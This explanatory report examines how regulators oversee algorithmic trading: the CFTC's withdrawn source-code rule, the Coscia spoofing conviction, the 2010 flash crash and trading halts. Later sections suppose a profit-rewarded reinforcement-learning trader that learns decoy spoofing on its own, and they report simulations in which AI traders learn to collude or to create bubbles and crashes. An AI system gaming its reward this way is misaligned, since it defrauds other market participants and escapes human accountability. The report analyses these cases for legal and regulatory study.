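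The controversy arose because the proposal, by cross-reference, would have made firms keep their source code under the CFTC's general rule on records, which lets any representative of the CFTC or the Department of Justice inspect the records. *Proposed CFTC Regulation To Impact Algorithmic Trading and Traders*, a summary by the law firm Katten, explains that firms would have had to keep the code for five years and produce it "without subpoena or other process of law".

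The commissioners voted unanimously to publish the proposal for comment, although one of them, J. Christopher Giancarlo, had serious doubts about it and objected particularly to the source code provision. The commission received 54 comment letters, many of which expressed the same concern. One commenter wondered whether Microsoft would have to give the regulator access to Excel's source code if a trader built an algorithm in a spreadsheet.

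### The 2016 revision

In a supplement, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), the CFTC replied that some commenters might have misunderstood its plan. It said it had never meant to receive code routinely or store it centrally. Firms would keep their own code, and the CFTC would ask for it when needed, for example after a market disruption.

The revision also took source code out of the general rule on records. To see it, staff would need the commissioners themselves to approve a subpoena or a "special call", a formal demand for information. Staff would use subpoenas to investigate suspected violations, and special calls when those monitoring the markets might want to understand an unusual event before anyone suspected wrongdoing.

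The plan would have required firms to keep three kinds of records for five years: their source code, the history of changes to it, and the logs of their trading systems' actions. They would have had to keep change histories and logs only if they already produced them in the ordinary course of business. The plan would have covered firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months, which the agency estimated at about 120 firms. It explicitly excluded Excel's own code.

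The commissioners approved the revision by two votes to one, with Giancarlo against.

### The case for access

Investigators who have only order records must infer why an algorithm acted. An algorithm that cancels its orders whenever the price falls by a certain amount can look the same in those records as one that cancels them because a data feed has failed. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the CFTC that reconstructing manipulative algorithms from market data alone was an "impossible task". The group considered the source code provisions the most important part of the proposal because they would let the agency find out what had gone wrong after a disruption.

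Supporters also wanted people and programs to be treated equally. Massad (2016), in *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Approval of Supplemental Proposal*, described preserved code as the equivalent of the records that human traders had kept for years. At the CFTC's *Open Meeting of the Commission to Consider a Supplemental Proposal* (2016), he asked what staff would do if a floor trader's activity looked abnormal but nobody knew whether he had broken a rule. Vince McGonagle, of the market oversight division, answered that they could contact the trader and ask for his records without a vote of the commissioners. The revised rule would therefore have given an algorithm's code more protection than a floor trader's records.

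CFTC staff already reviewed commercial secrets such as traders' strategies, inventories and production forecasts. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority.

### The case against

Source code is usually an automated trader's most valuable asset, according to *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016), a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Giancarlo argued in 2015 that source code differs from ordinary trading records because it reveals what a firm will buy or sell when certain events occur.

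Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, argued that source code held by the government could be stolen. Hackers had taken 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency. A former employee of a banking regulator had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives, which he could not find when the regulator asked for them back. Giancarlo wanted the rule to require staff to read code only on the firm's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and to return it afterwards. The CFTC had mentioned the first two arrangements as possibilities but had not written them into the rule.

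Giancarlo objected mainly on due process grounds. A firm that receives a subpoena can ask a judge to narrow it or to change how and when the firm must comply. Markets Media reported that a trader who received a special call under the proposal would have had no right to object in court. Giancarlo argued that because both routes required a vote of the commissioners, the special call would be no faster and would only take away the code owner's chance to contest the demand.

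The CFTC issued subpoenas for enforcement, not surveillance, so the special call would also have given surveillance staff a clear route to the code before anyone opened an investigation. But this does not explain why the code's owner should have no hearing. The CFTC could have answered much of the objection by letting firms challenge a special call before a judge, with a short deadline for urgent cases.

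Giancarlo also warned that other governments would copy the rule. The United States had opposed Chinese demands for American companies' source code, and he thought it would struggle to keep doing so if an American agency made similar demands.

Other critics told the CFTC that its staff would be unable to understand the code or that the agency lacked the resources to study it. The plan would also have made firms that rented an algorithm responsible for providing its code, which software vendors usually refuse to show customers. The Alternative Investment Management Association, which represents hedge funds, warned that vendors would stop supplying these firms.

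### Withdrawal and the risk principles

Massad announced in January 2017 that he was leaving the CFTC. WatersTechnology's *The Death Knell Sounds for Reg AT's Source-Code Provision*, a trade-press article from that week, predicted that Giancarlo would gain influence and that the provision might not survive. The commissioners never held a final vote on the rule.

In June 2020 the commissioners of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) voted three to two to withdraw its plan for regulating automated trading. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejected three of the plan's central ideas: registering more trading firms, prescribing detailed risk controls, and making firms hand over source code without a subpoena. Brian Quintenz, who voted with the majority, called the source code provision "likely unconstitutional". Dan Berkovitz, who voted against withdrawal,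 conceded that parts of the plan "may have been a bridge too far" but thought the rest still had value.

The replacement, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), puts duties on the exchanges. A futures exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions caused by electronic trading. It must also apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The exchange complies if its rules and controls are "reasonably designed" for the purpose. The commissioners adopted the principles by four votes to one (Sullivan & Cromwell, *CFTC Electronic Trading Rules*, 2020). Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, supported them as "an incremental step" that binds exchanges directly and traders only indirectly.

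Rostin Behnam, who voted against both the withdrawal and the principles, pointed out that the new rule was three sentences long, while Regulation AT had filled more than six pages. He thought it required exchanges to do little more than they already did. In autumn 2019, activity in one interest-rate future had reportedly increased the volume of data tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat offenders, but only afterwards. Behnam argued that mandatory message limits could have prevented the surge.

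Better Markets called the principles too vague to enforce. The CFTC replied that it had enforced similar principles before, including in 2019, when it brought a case over inadequate risk policies against the Options Clearing Corporation, which stands between buyers and sellers of options. That case shows that the agency can punish an institution for poor controls, but it is little evidence that investigators could obtain the records they need from a trading firm, because none of the three principles requires firms to preserve code or logs.

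### What code reveals about a faulty installation

Suppose a firm updates only seven of its eight servers, as Knight Capital did, and the one still running old software misreads a setting and sends unwanted orders. An investigator who read only the new code would find nothing wrong with it, because the fault comes from running two versions at once.

The investigator would make faster progress with the system's logs. If they showed that every unwanted order came from the eighth server, the investigator would find out which version it was running, then read the old code to see why that version misread the setting. Participants at a CFTC meeting in June 2016 similarly said that logs might show whether market data, a changed setting or the code itself had triggered an algorithm's behavior, so the agency added logs to its proposal.

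Reading Knight's code in advance would probably not have prevented the accident. When the CFTC cited the loss in support of Regulation AT, it emphasized the proposed rules on testing and written procedures and did not mention the code repository.

### What code reveals about a learned model

A neural network's strategy lies in its weights, the numbers set during training, so two firms could run identical code and one could buy while the other sold. An agency that received only the code would learn very little about either firm's strategy.

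The 2016 definition of source code was broader than the term's ordinary meaning. It included "configuration files and parameters used to carry out the trading", which would naturally cover a model's weights. It probably did not cover training data, which a firm uses to develop a model rather than to trade. Investigators might need that data to decide whether the developers had been careless, for example by training the model only on calm markets.

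Investigators can run a model even when its weights are hard to interpret. Suppose a model sold 5,000 contracts at 10:42 on a day when prices collapsed. Investigators could load the weights it used that morning, feed in the market data it received, and check that it produced the same order. They could then change one input at a time. If correcting a faulty price made the order disappear, they would have found what triggered the sale.

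This only works if the firm has kept the exact version of the model and everything it received as input. If the model makes random choices, the firm must also have recorded how it generated them. Regulation AT would have required firms to keep logs they already produced, but not to start recording their models' inputs. A firm that retrained its model every trading day would have had about 1,250 sets of weights to store over five years.

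A model that belongs to an outside supplier is harder to preserve. A trading firm that pays to use a general-purpose AI model over the internet normally has no copy of the weights, and the supplier may have retired the version the firm used by the time investigators ask for it. Regulation AT would still have held the firm responsible for producing the records, which it could have done only if the supplier had agreed to keep old versions and give investigators access to them.

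### Keeping code and approving it

Regulation AT would not have required firms to get their code approved before using it. Approving code in advance would take far more staff. If each of the 120 firms made one material change a week, the CFTC would receive 6,240 changes a year. If each review took an expert two weeks, the agency would need about 260 full-time experts. A firm whose approved algorithm later failed could also blame the agency for missing the fault, which would weaken the firm's accountability.

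Treating source code as evidence avoids most of these problems. Investigators read it only after an event, when they know which orders to explain and which version of the code produced them. The firm remains responsible for its program because the government has not approved it.

The duty to keep code was also much less controversial than the CFTC's access to it. The Managed Funds Association, another hedge fund group, opposed a "repository" but supported a requirement to preserve code and track material changes. The commissioners dropped this duty when they withdrew Regulation AT, although it was not one of the three ideas they singled out for rejection. The CFTC could propose it again and rely on subpoenas for access. Without such a duty, a firm may overwrite the version that investigators need before a subpoena arrives.

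### Descriptions instead of code in Europe

European supervisors have a power that falls between reading code and relying on order records. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, a national authority can require a firm to describe the nature of its algorithmic trading strategies, the limits on its systems, its main compliance and risk controls, and how it tests its systems. The authority can ask for this regularly or once, and for further information at any time, without having to suspect a violation. The firm must keep records on these matters that are good enough for the authority to check its compliance.

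The article does not mention source code. "Further information" is broad enough that an authority might try to ask for code, but a supervisor can understand the listed items without being a programmer. The FCA worked mainly from such documents in its review of ten firms.

For a learned model, a description can be more useful than code because it can state what the model is supposed to predict, what data it uses and how large a position it may take. The supervisor can then compare the description with the firm's orders. If a firm says its algorithm never holds more than 500 contracts and the records show 3,000, the supervisor has grounds to act without knowing how the algorithm works.

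However, a description contains only what the firm knows and chooses to disclose. After the faulty installation, the firm would have described its new software in good faith but been wrong about the eighth server. A dishonest firm could describe one strategy and run another, as with the reports India requires. In either case, the supervisor would need logs, and perhaps the code, to find out what had been running.

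### What American regulators can still obtain

The CFTC can still obtain source code by subpoena. McGonagle and Massad said at the 2016 meeting that its enforcement staff had done so several times, while its market surveillance staff had never sought any. In a manipulation case, the code and its designers' testimony can be used as evidence in court.

Registered firms must also keep their books and records open to inspection by CFTC staff. McGonagle called it an "open question" whether the existing rules on records covered source code. The 2020 withdrawal did not settle this, but it committed the agency not to pursue new rules compelling firms to disclose code without a subpoena. Firms that trade only their own money often do not have to register, so these inspections miss some large algorithmic traders. About 50 of the 120 firms that Regulation AT was expected to cover would have had to register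 for the first time.

In the stock markets, the SEC can also issue subpoenas, and its examiners can inspect registered brokers' records without first alleging a violation. They can ask for a broker's written controls, test results and records of software changes, and question the staff responsible for them.

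## Proving manipulation from orders: Coscia and algorithms that learn

In autumn 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, of spoofing and commodities fraud. Prosecutors relied on exchanges' records of his orders and on testimony from the programmer who designed his software. A judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2017. If a program had learned the same strategy on its own, the exchanges would have had the same records, but no programmer could have described an instruction to deceive.

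Congress outlawed spoofing in the futures markets in 2010, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Judge Ripple explained in the appeals court's opinion, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), that the prosecutors had to prove Coscia intended to cancel his large orders when he placed them. For the spoofing charge, they did not have to prove that he had moved the market.

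### Two-thirds of a second in the copper market

Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and traded with them for about ten weeks from August 2011. One round in copper futures went as follows, with prices in the exchange's notation, where the smallest step is 5 points.

1. Coscia placed an order to sell five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market price.
2. He then placed much larger orders to buy, at 32740, 32745 and finally 32750. These looked like growing demand, and another trader bought his five contracts at 32755.
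3. To buy five contracts back, he placed a small order at 32750 and large orders to sell 184 contracts, at 32770 and then 32765. These looked like growing supply, and someone sold him five contracts at 32750.
4. He cancelled the large orders.

The round took about two-thirds of a second and gained him one price step on five contracts. Coscia repeated the pattern tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million, so an average round earned him no more than about $140. A witness from one trading firm said it had lost $480 to him in 400 milliseconds, and a witness from another put its total loss in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

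### What the orders showed

Cancelling orders is not suspicious in itself. Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and argued that nothing concrete distinguished his cancelled orders from theirs. The prosecutors used statistics to answer this argument.

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
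| Share filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Share left on the market for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

His average order was also about sixteen times the size of his average trade. For other traders, the ratio ranged from 0.91 to 2.64.

Comparing Coscia's large and small orders is especially informative because a nervous trader or a fast market might explain a high cancellation rate, but either should have affected both sizes. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. Of the traders he had looked at from that period, only Coscia had completely different rates for small and large orders.

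These figures could still have an innocent explanation. A large order exposes a trader to a larger loss, so he might reasonably withdraw it sooner. Coscia said something like this at his trial. He had also told the CFTC that he had watched the market for years and noticed more trading when one side was larger than the other.

### What the programmer knew

Testimony from Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, made the innocent explanation hard to believe. He said that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were meant to "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted other traders' algorithms to react.

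Park also said the software cancelled a large order when a set time had passed, usually milliseconds, when another trader had filled part of it, or when the small order on the other side was complete. A trader who wants to buy fifty contracts has little reason to cancel the order after buying five. The last rule is even more revealing, because it means the large order had no further use once the small one had traded.

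Coscia's lawyers compared his orders with lawful ones that are also cancelled under certain conditions, such as a fill-or-kill order, which is cancelled unless someone fills all of it at once. The court replied that traders place lawful orders hoping they will trade, whereas Coscia always meant to cancel his large ones. The combination of rules in his software supports this. It cancelled a large order if nobody traded with it, if somebody traded with part of it, or if the small order was filled. Almost the only way to fill a large order was to take all of it before any of these rules applied.

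The court upheld the spoofing conviction on six pieces of evidence, four of which were statistics about orders and two of which came from Park's testimony. It said that no single piece necessarily established spoofing and relied on all six together, so it did not decide whether the statistics alone would have been enough. American courts allow juries to infer intent from circumstances, so prosecutors could try a case without a programmer's testimony, but they would have a weaker answer to a defendant who said he was only managing his risk.

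### The records behind the statistics

Prosecutors could calculate these figures because the exchanges had kept the cancelled orders. A record of completed trades alone would have left out 99.92% of the large orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. It would have shown mostly Coscia buying and selling a few contracts at a time for a small profit.

For American shares and share options, the Consolidated Audit Trail now holds this information for the whole market. It does not cover futures, so prosecutors in a case like Coscia's would still depend on the exchanges. The SEC adopted the rule that created the audit trail in 2012, but the exchanges did not report it fully working until July 2024. Before that, investigators had to combine records from different sources, which was slow and often introduced errors.

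Suppose a spoofer places his small orders through one broker and his large orders through another. Each broker sees only half of the pattern, but an investigator can use the customer code in the audit trail to combine the halves. The sequence of orders may still be unclear, because the whole scheme takes less than a second and the two brokers' clocks can differ by a tenth of a second.

The operators' right to delete data after three years could also make manipulation harder to prove. When a grand jury indicted Coscia on 1 October 2014, most of his orders were already more than three years old. If the same limit had applied to the records of his trading, investigators would have needed to notice him early and copy the data before it could be deleted.

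The cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail has put its future in question. The SEC estimated in 2016 that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. After cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million. In 2025 a federal appeal court threw out the SEC's order on how to pay for the system. The American Securities Association, which opposes much of the data collection, calls it a "honeypot" of investors' information (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control*). FINRA (2026) argues that a consolidated record is essential to supervising the markets.

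According to Legis1, the SEC's November 2026 proposal to run the system itself would require firms to check their clocks before the market opens and during the day, and to keep the results for at least three years. These records would help an investigator judge how far to trust the sequence of events, though the permitted error for most clocks would stay the same. The SEC has not said when it will adopt a final rule.

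### A decoy nobody asked for

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, so that it comes to favour the actions that earned the highest rewards. Suppose a firm trains a trading algorithm this way and rewards it only for profit. During training, the algorithm happens to place a large sell order, the price dips, and it buys at the lower price. After many repetitions, it places large sell orders whenever it is about to buy, and cancels them before anyone can fill them.

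A learning algorithm's fill rates could match Coscia's exactly. Yet its developers could truthfully testify that nobody had asked for decoy orders, and its code would contain no rule linking the large orders to the small ones.

If the firm had kept the model and its inputs, investigators could replay the trading without the small order. If the model no longer placed the large orders, they were there to help the small one. But this shows only the function of the orders, and the American offence requires that a person intended to cancel them.

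A prosecutor would therefore look for someone at the firm who knew about the manipulation. If simulations or surveillance alerts had revealed the pattern, and a manager had read them and let the algorithm keep trading, that decision might establish intent. If nobody at the firm knew, an investigator could probably prove carelessness at most. A firm that doesn't check its simulations for manipulation is therefore safer from this charge than one that does, unless another rule requires it to check.

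### Simulated traders that learn to hold back

Economists have shown in simulations that learning algorithms can arrive at a harmful strategy without being instructed to. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied collusion, where traders who should compete hold back to earn more together.

A simplified example shows why speculators can profit more by each buying less. A share trades at €100, and two speculators know that it will be worth €112 by the evening. Every 1,000 shares they buy push the price up by €1. If each thinks only of his own profit, each buys 4,000 shares. The price rises to €108, and each makes €4 a share, or €16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price stops at €106 and each makes €18,000. The sellers receive less, and the price is further from the true value.

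Each speculator is tempted to cheat. If one cheats by buying 4,500 shares while the other buys 3,000, the cheat makes €20,250 and the other only €13,500. Human traders would normally need an agreement, or at least a shared understanding, to resist.

In the simulated market of Dou and colleagues, at least two speculators trade a new asset each period and know its true value. "Noise traders" buy and sell at random. Other investors respond to the price but ignore news about the asset's value. A market maker takes the other side of trades and sees only the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders. It sets the price to limit both pricing errors and the cost of holding the asset.

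A separate Q-learning program controls each speculator. Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the program keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. Here the situation consists of the previous price, the previous asset's true value and the current asset's true value. After each trade the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

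The number α sets how much weight the program gives to its latest experience, and ρ sets how much it gives to future profit. At first the program often picks actions at random to test them, but over time it increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. The programs cannot communicate, and nothing in their code refers to the other speculators.

### Two routes to the same profits

Across a wide range of conditions, the programs earned more than competing traders would have. The researchers found two ways this happened, which they call "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

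The route through artificial intelligence depends on punishment. The programs learned to trade cautiously as long as the previous price had moved only moderately. After a large move, which could mean that someone had traded aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while, which made cheating not worthwhile. In the example above, a price of €107.50 instead of €106 would set off the punishment. This works only if the price indicates how the other speculators traded. When the noise traders' random orders are large, a high price may have nothing to do with cheating, and the punishment stops working.

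In those noisier markets the programs still made excess profits, because of a bias in how they learn. Suppose an aggressive trade earns €20 on average, but random orders make each result either a loss of €200 or a gain of €240, while a cautious trade reliably earns €15. The program starts with the correct estimate of €20 for the aggressive trade, α is 0.1, and the example ignores future profits. After one bad result the estimate falls to −€2, so the program switches to the cautious trade and may never try the aggressive one often enough to correct its mistake. After one good result the estimate rises to €42, but the program then keeps making the aggressive trade, and further results bring the estimate back down. Because only bad luck has a lasting effect, every program ends up too cautious, which raises profits for all of them.

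More collusion made it harder to trade without moving the price and left prices further from the assets' true values, whether the collusion was based on punishment or on biased learning. Both kinds increased when there were fewer speculators. More noise weakened collusion based on punishment but strengthened collusion based on biased learning, so a regulator could not get rid of both by making prices more or less revealing.

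In a later study, the same economists gave the programs some ability to plan. Goldstein (2026), in a presentation for a European Central Bank forum, reported that these programs learned to buy together, creating a bubble, and then sell together, which led to a crash-like fall in the price. That is closer to manipulation than holding back is, because the programs profit by moving the price away from the asset's value.

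### How far the simulations apply to real markets

Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning and that leading hedge funds are adopting AI. But their experiments do not show that algorithms collude in any real market, and Goldstein says that a lack of data makes this hard to study. Order records would not settle the question either, because a trader who buys 3,000 shares when he might have bought 4,000 leaves a record of a normal order, unlike the hundreds of thousands of abnormal orders in Coscia's records.

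Collusion is also easier in the simulated market than in many real ones. The simulation has a small, fixed group of speculators who know the asset's exact value, and its rules never change. In a real market, another firm could notice the gap between €106 and €112 and buy the shares itself, and human traders might do the same. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI outperforms people who reason strategically. Goldstein says early theoretical work suggests that people may keep an advantage in many cases.

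Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms carry over to the real world better than experiments on people. This is plausible for the trading algorithms themselves, since a firm could run the same program in a laboratory and in a market, but using the same program does not make the laboratory's market more realistic.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues' paper says there was none. Some holding back is normal, since even the competing speculators in the example stop at 4,000 shares to avoid raising the price they pay. However, the experiments measure profits above that competitive level. Dou and colleagues also concede that some economists would not call the biased-learning result collusion. A different name would not change the effect on prices, but it could change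 the legal outcome, because competition law generally punishes agreements.

Two papers from 2026 study more realistic traders. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* uses deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, to study programs that must each sell a holding of the same asset by a deadline. If one sells quickly, the price falls for the others. The study makes one program depart from the shared pattern and observes whether the others punish it. A deadline should make punishment harder, because lower prices cannot hurt a program that has already sold everything. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* examines whether market agents built on language models use punishment.

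A regulator could use this test, but it would need working copies of several firms' models and a realistic market to run them in. The test would also detect only collusion that depends on punishment. It would miss programs that are cautious because of biased learning, since they would not retaliate, although the harm would be much the same.

### What a regulator would have to prove

American competition law has the same gap as spoofing law, because enforcers look for communication or shared intent, and the simulated programs had neither. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues that a focus on open communication misses how learning algorithms coordinate, which is by using information from the market itself. It also warns against banning all such exchange of information, because algorithms need it to adapt to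 the market. The law would then have to distinguish harmful coordination from ordinary learning.

Lawmakers could instead judge the effect of the orders, the quality of the firm's supervision, or the harm. The table applies each standard to the algorithm that learned on its own to place decoys and to a group of algorithms that learned to hold back.

| Standard | What the authority must prove | Learned decoy orders | Learned collusion |
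|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, as in the US spoofing ban | A person meant to cancel the orders when placing them | Fails unless someone knew | Does not apply |
| Effect, as in EU market abuse law | The orders were likely to mislead others or produce an artificial price | Can succeed | Doubtful, because every order is genuine |
| Failure to supervise | The firm's surveillance or controls were inadequate | Succeeds if adequate surveillance would have found the pattern | Unlikely, because each firm sees only its own orders |
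| Strict liability | The algorithm caused harm | Succeeds | Needs an estimate of the competitive price |

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, bans orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It expressly covers algorithmic trading and cancelled orders. An authority can fine a firm without proving intent, though a separate directive requires EU countries to have criminal penalties for serious, intentional manipulation. If an algorithm learned to place decoy orders, the authority could rely on statistics like those in Coscia's case, even though nobody had programmed it to do so.

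Any large order that a trader later cancels may have misled someone, so a test based only on effects would catch many honest traders. The regulation therefore gives firms a defence if they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the authorities have formally accepted. The regulator can bring its case without understanding the model, but a firm that cannot explain why its model placed the orders will struggle to give a legitimate reason.

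A regulator can also charge a firm with failing to watch for manipulation, rather than with manipulation itself. The FCA did this in its 2022 case against Citigroup, as did Nasdaq in its case against TD Arranged Services. In the United States, the CFTC treats poor supervision by a registered firm as a violation in its own right, but not every trading firm is registered. The SEC's statutory charge of failing to supervise requires that someone under the broker's supervision has broken the law. If spoofing requires intent and nobody had any, there may be no such violation, and the SEC would have to rely on other duties, such as those in the market access rule.

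Under this standard, firms no longer benefit from failing to check their simulations for manipulation, because a firm that never checks is easier to charge. The standard is also fair to firms, since each has to do only what is reasonable. But a firm with reasonable surveillance is not liable even if its algorithm has taken money from other traders.

Some legal scholars have considered strict liability, which would make firms liable for the harm their algorithms cause, regardless of what they knew or how careful they were. The main objection is that this punishes a firm for something it could not have foreseen. A firm might test its algorithm thoroughly and still have to pay because the algorithm behaved differently among programs it had not encountered before. Small firms might stop using learning algorithms, including ones that make markets work better.

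The objection is weaker than it first appears in the case of decoy orders, because a firm can know that a program rewarded only for profit may find a dishonest way to earn it, even if the firm cannot predict the exact trick. The traders on the other side had even less chance to foresee the harm, and no control over the algorithm. The strength of the objection also depends on the remedy. If the learned decoys earned a firm €300,000 before anyone noticed, making it return the money would only take away a gain it should not have had. A large fine would be harder to justify, and prison, the penalty Coscia received, would make no sense for a manager who neither knew of the pattern nor had reason to suspect it.

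The objection is much stronger for learned collusion. Each firm's algorithm may be harmless alone and become harmful only because other firms' algorithms have learned to trade the same way. No firm can test for this without its competitors' programs, and a court would have to decide how to divide liability among the firms.

The court would also need to know what the price would have been if the algorithms had competed. Dou and colleagues could calculate this because they designed the market. In a real market, nobody knows whether a firm bought 3,000 shares because its algorithm had learned to collude or because it was unsure what the shares were worth. Ordering the firm to buy 4,000 would force it to take a risk it may have had good reason to avoid. In the simulations, collusion weakened as the number of informed speculators grew, so making it easier for new firms to compete may do more good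 than trying to decide which existing firms to punish.

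## The 2010 flash crash and the risk of AI traders moving together

Trading algorithms can also damage a market by all selling at once, even if nobody is manipulating prices and every firm stays within its limits. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Regulators responded with automatic trading halts, which work even when nobody knows why prices are falling. Central banks are now studying whether AI agents could cause a similar collapse and whether halts would contain it.

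### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000. News that affects the whole stock market usually moves the E-mini's price first.

Staff of the SEC and the CFTC published a joint report on the crash in September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report at length and adds an analysis of the accounts that traded. At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The company was Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article cited in Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*. The company's execution algorithm was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute,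 "without regard to price or time". A sale of that size would normally have taken about five hours, but this one took about twenty minutes.

Tying sales to volume can create a feedback loop. Suppose 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders buy those contracts and quickly resell them to one another, volume might double to 40,000. The algorithm then sells 3,600, even though no one has bought the contracts to hold, and it doesn't slow down when the price falls. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day.

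High-frequency traders were among the first to buy from the fund, but they do not hold large positions for long. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, which together rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, about 5% of what the fund wanted to sell. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

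At that moment the exchange's system paused trading for five seconds. According to the IFM, an education body for the futures industry, the pause was designed to prevent a chain of stop-loss orders, in which one fall in the price triggers sales that cause the next. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, which gave them time to offer to buy. When trading resumed, the price steadied. According to CME Group, it rose by more than 40 points, almost 4%, in the next three minutes.

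Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. For some sell orders, the only bids available were placeholders of a penny, which dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. By 3:08, the E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop, and most shares had also recovered.

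### The dispute over the cause

The joint report traced the crash to the fund's sale and how other traders' algorithms reacted to it. CME Group objected the next day that the sale was a lawful hedge that made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund made less than 5% of all sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

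CME Group had an interest in defending its own market, but its last figure fits the joint report, in which the fund sold fewer than half of its contracts before the pause. The fund could still have started the fall if its early sales used up the fast traders' capacity to buy and other people's sales then pushed the price down.

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. The 16 accounts managed their holdings during the fall much as they had on the previous three days. They usually took the last contracts available at a price just before it moved, which left slower traders with a worse price. On a calm day this speeds up price changes slightly, but on 6 May it added to a fall already under way. Outsiders cannot easily check the analysis because the data are confidential, and the CFTC later cut off academic access to them.

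In April 2015 American prosecutors brought 22 charges against Navinder Sarao, a trader accused of using spoofing algorithms in the E-mini just before the crash, according to Encyclopedia.pub, an online reference work. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. His orders may have weakened the market, but his plea does not establish how much they contributed to the crash, because spoofing is a crime whether or not it moves prices.

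### Why each firm can pass its checks

CME Group said its credit controls, limits on order size and price bands all worked as designed that day. The fund's algorithm followed its instructions, and the high-frequency traders kept their positions small. A supervisor who reviewed these firms one at a time might have questioned the fund's decision to sell without a price limit, but would have found little wrong with the others.

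Suppose fifty firms each run a program that sells $20 million of shares if the market falls 2%. Each sale is within the firm's limits, and each firm has tested its program on recorded data that did not include the other 49 programs. If the market falls 2%, the programs together sell $1 billion of shares, which may push prices low enough to trigger other firms' programs. Each firm has a kill function but no obvious reason to use it, because its own program appears to be reducing risk as intended.

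Noticing the danger in advance requires comparing the firms' programs or simulating them together. An alternative is to watch the market price and halt all trading when it moves too far.

### Halts for the whole market and for single shares

American exchanges have had rules for halting the whole market since 1988, the year after a severe crash. In 2010 those rules applied only if the Dow Jones index fell by at least 10%. At its lowest point during the flash crash, the index was about 9% below where it had started the day, so trading continued.

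The exchanges tightened the rules in 2012. A halt now depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. A 7% fall stops trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% trigger would probably have halted trading on 6 May 2010.

Regulators also introduced trading pauses for individual companies' shares. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Helps Chop Off Fat-Finger Mistakes* reported the SEC's first proposal, in May 2010, for a pause whenever a share moved 10% within five minutes. Such a pause starts only after somebody has traded at a bad price. Regulators later replaced it with price bands, known as limit up-limit down, which block trades outside a set range. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes the version for large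 companies' shares, which may not trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. For example, a share with an average price of $40 cannot trade below $38. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

### Evidence that halts help

The recovery after the five-second pause in 2010 is the best-known evidence for trading halts. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that exchanges should use short pauses more, followed by an orderly reopening where buyers and sellers submit their orders before anyone trades. But a pause at the steepest point of a fall will often come just before a recovery, so some of the rebound might have happened without the pause.

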